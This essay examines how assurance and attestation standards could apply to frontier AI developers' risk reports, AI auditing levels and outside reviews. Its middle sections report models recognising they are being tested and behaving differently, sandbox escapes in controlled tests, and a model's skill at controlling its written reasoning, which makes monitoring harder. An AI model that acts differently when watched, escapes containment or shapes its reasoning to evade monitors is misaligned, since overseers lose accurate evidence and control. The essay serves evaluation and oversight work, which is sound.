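The most important assumption may be that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a harmful action has to get past a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer, and each stops 90% of attempts. If their failures are unrelated, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If whatever gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, one in 100 does. A practitioner should therefore test the safeguards together as well as one at a time.

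> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the stated assumptions do not provide a reasonable basis for the forecast. The forecast assumes that the listed safeguards remain in operation and that no single method defeats several of them. Actual results may differ materially.

This conclusion would go out of date quickly. Anthropic changed what its cyber safeguards allow between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so a practitioner who had attested the earlier version would have to examine the new one.

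### When a model recognises the test

A further problem, with no equivalent in carbon accounting, is that an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, even if nobody at the developer wants it to. A factory manager in Gujarat could run the filters harder on the day of an audit, but the smoke could not change by itself in response to the auditor.

Anthropic tries to measure whether a model thinks it is being tested by looking at its internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test, and that this had shaped a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model usually considered that it might be in an alignment test.

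The rate at which a model recognizes tests does not show how much its results have shifted, or in which direction. The model might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it assumes that nothing it does is real. In all four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate the size or direction of the effect for Mythos 5.2.

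Suppose the 31 failures in 1,000 trials divide like this:

| | Trials | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model treated the trial as a test | 800 | 8 | 1.0% |
| Model did not | 200 | 23 | 11.5% |
| All trials | 1,000 | 31 | 3.1% |

If the model seldom suspects a test in ordinary use, the second row is the better guide. Its rate of 11.5% is far above the 2.2% to 4.4% interval because that interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between tests and ordinary use. Comparing trials in this way is imperfect, since those that seemed real may also have been harder. If a model suspects a test in nearly every trial, too few other trials remain for a comparison.

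The practitioner can therefore still give reasonable assurance that a test produced a certain rate, but has much weaker grounds for applying the rate elsewhere. This also affects comparisons between models. Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes by Mythos 5.2 in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The lower rate could mean that the newer model is safer or that it is better at recognising the tests.

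Records of ordinary use help because such use gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested, but they contain few of the extreme situations that matter most. Reading the model's written reasoning is less helpful than it once was. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. At a minimum, a practitioner should insist that a developer publish the recognition rate beside the failure rate.

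### AI Assurance Levels

Limited and reasonable assurance were not designed for models that adapt to tests or for companies that might hide a training run. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) instead, with rough cost estimates.

| Level | Length | Access | Resistance to deception | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Relies heavily on what the company says; cannot detect intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
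| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to the systems' internals; test logs, decision records and interviews | Can find negligence and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Can find most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Designed to work even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

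At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could state that they had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026, but they might become achievable in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon.

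The paper calls AAL-1 "limited assurance", but the term means something different in accounting. Under ISSA 5000, a practitioner giving limited assurance needs the same access as for reasonable assurance and must investigate signs of a material misstatement. An AAL-1 auditor has restricted access from the start and may be unable to follow up a suspicion. The paper accepts that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

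Limited and reasonable assurance also describe how confident a practitioner is that a particular statement meets its criteria, whereas an AAL describes how deeply the auditor has examined a company and how much deception the examination could withstand. Evidence from an AAL-2 audit could support reasonable assurance that Anthropic ran a test, but even an AAL-4 audit could not support reasonable assurance that the risk is low if nobody had defined "low".

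AALs deal with dishonesty and change better than ISSA 5000 does. A practitioner under ISSA 5000 may accept documents as genuine unless something raises doubt, while AAL-4 auditors would look for evidence that the company cannot easily forge. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a change to the model or its filters. A conclusion on last year's emissions doesn't need an expiry date because it covers a period that has ended.

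An attestation could use both scales by stating the level of assurance for each claim and the AAL of the examination behind it. Readers would then know how sure the practitioner was and what kind of cheating they could have missed.

### What outside reviewers have found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times, with very different access.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on the company's internal version of the August report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions when it checked the text. With no other evidence, they could test the report's argument but not the facts it relied on, so the review falls short of AAL-1 on access.

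For Mythos 5.2, METR could use the model and received some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain. METR received no payment, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. This arrangement resembles AAL-1.

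The deepest review covered the section on automated research. Anthropic gave METR the private version of the August report and extensive other data, which comes closer to AAL-2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it, a right that an assurance practitioner would also want.

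Access to the private version also revealed a difference in wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher overall figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was partly defensible because it believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low. A practitioner checking only whether the public sentence was true might have passed it, but one checking for fair presentation would probably have asked for a change, since readers could not tell how close the figure was to two.

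Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times and perhaps by as much as three, but tentatively accepted that misalignment risk was low. When informed people reach different answers from much the same evidence, the criterion is probably too vague to support an assurance conclusion.

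Other reviewers use only public documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how open and verifiable the cards are but does not assess the models' safety. Anthropic's August report and September card also each contain a review by Claude. A practitioner could use these reviews to find leads but could not treat the developer's own model as an independent reviewer.

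### Compliance and safety

Critics can object that attestation is better suited to checking compliance than safety. Of the five draft conclusions, the firmest are on whether Anthropic ran its tests, followed its steps and counted correctly. The conclusion on catastrophic risk expressly excludes any judgment of the risk itself. A developer with weak tests and excellent records could receive a clean attestation, and might then spend more on records than on better tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

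The objection is right about what a practitioner can sign, but the facts a practitioner can check also affect judgments about safety. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk because of incidents in its test records, and it found one of those incidents only because it was preparing evidence for an outsider. A judgment based on an incomplete list of incidents is unreliable, however well the developer reasons from it.

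The two tasks can also go to different people. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own tests and measures as well as verify the company's claims. METR already gives its own view of the risk, which is closer to a direct engagement than to attestation. If a practitioner had attested to the records behind the August report, METR and Anthropic could still have disagreed about the early warning threshold, but readers would have known that the disagreement was about what the evidence meant and not about whether it was complete.
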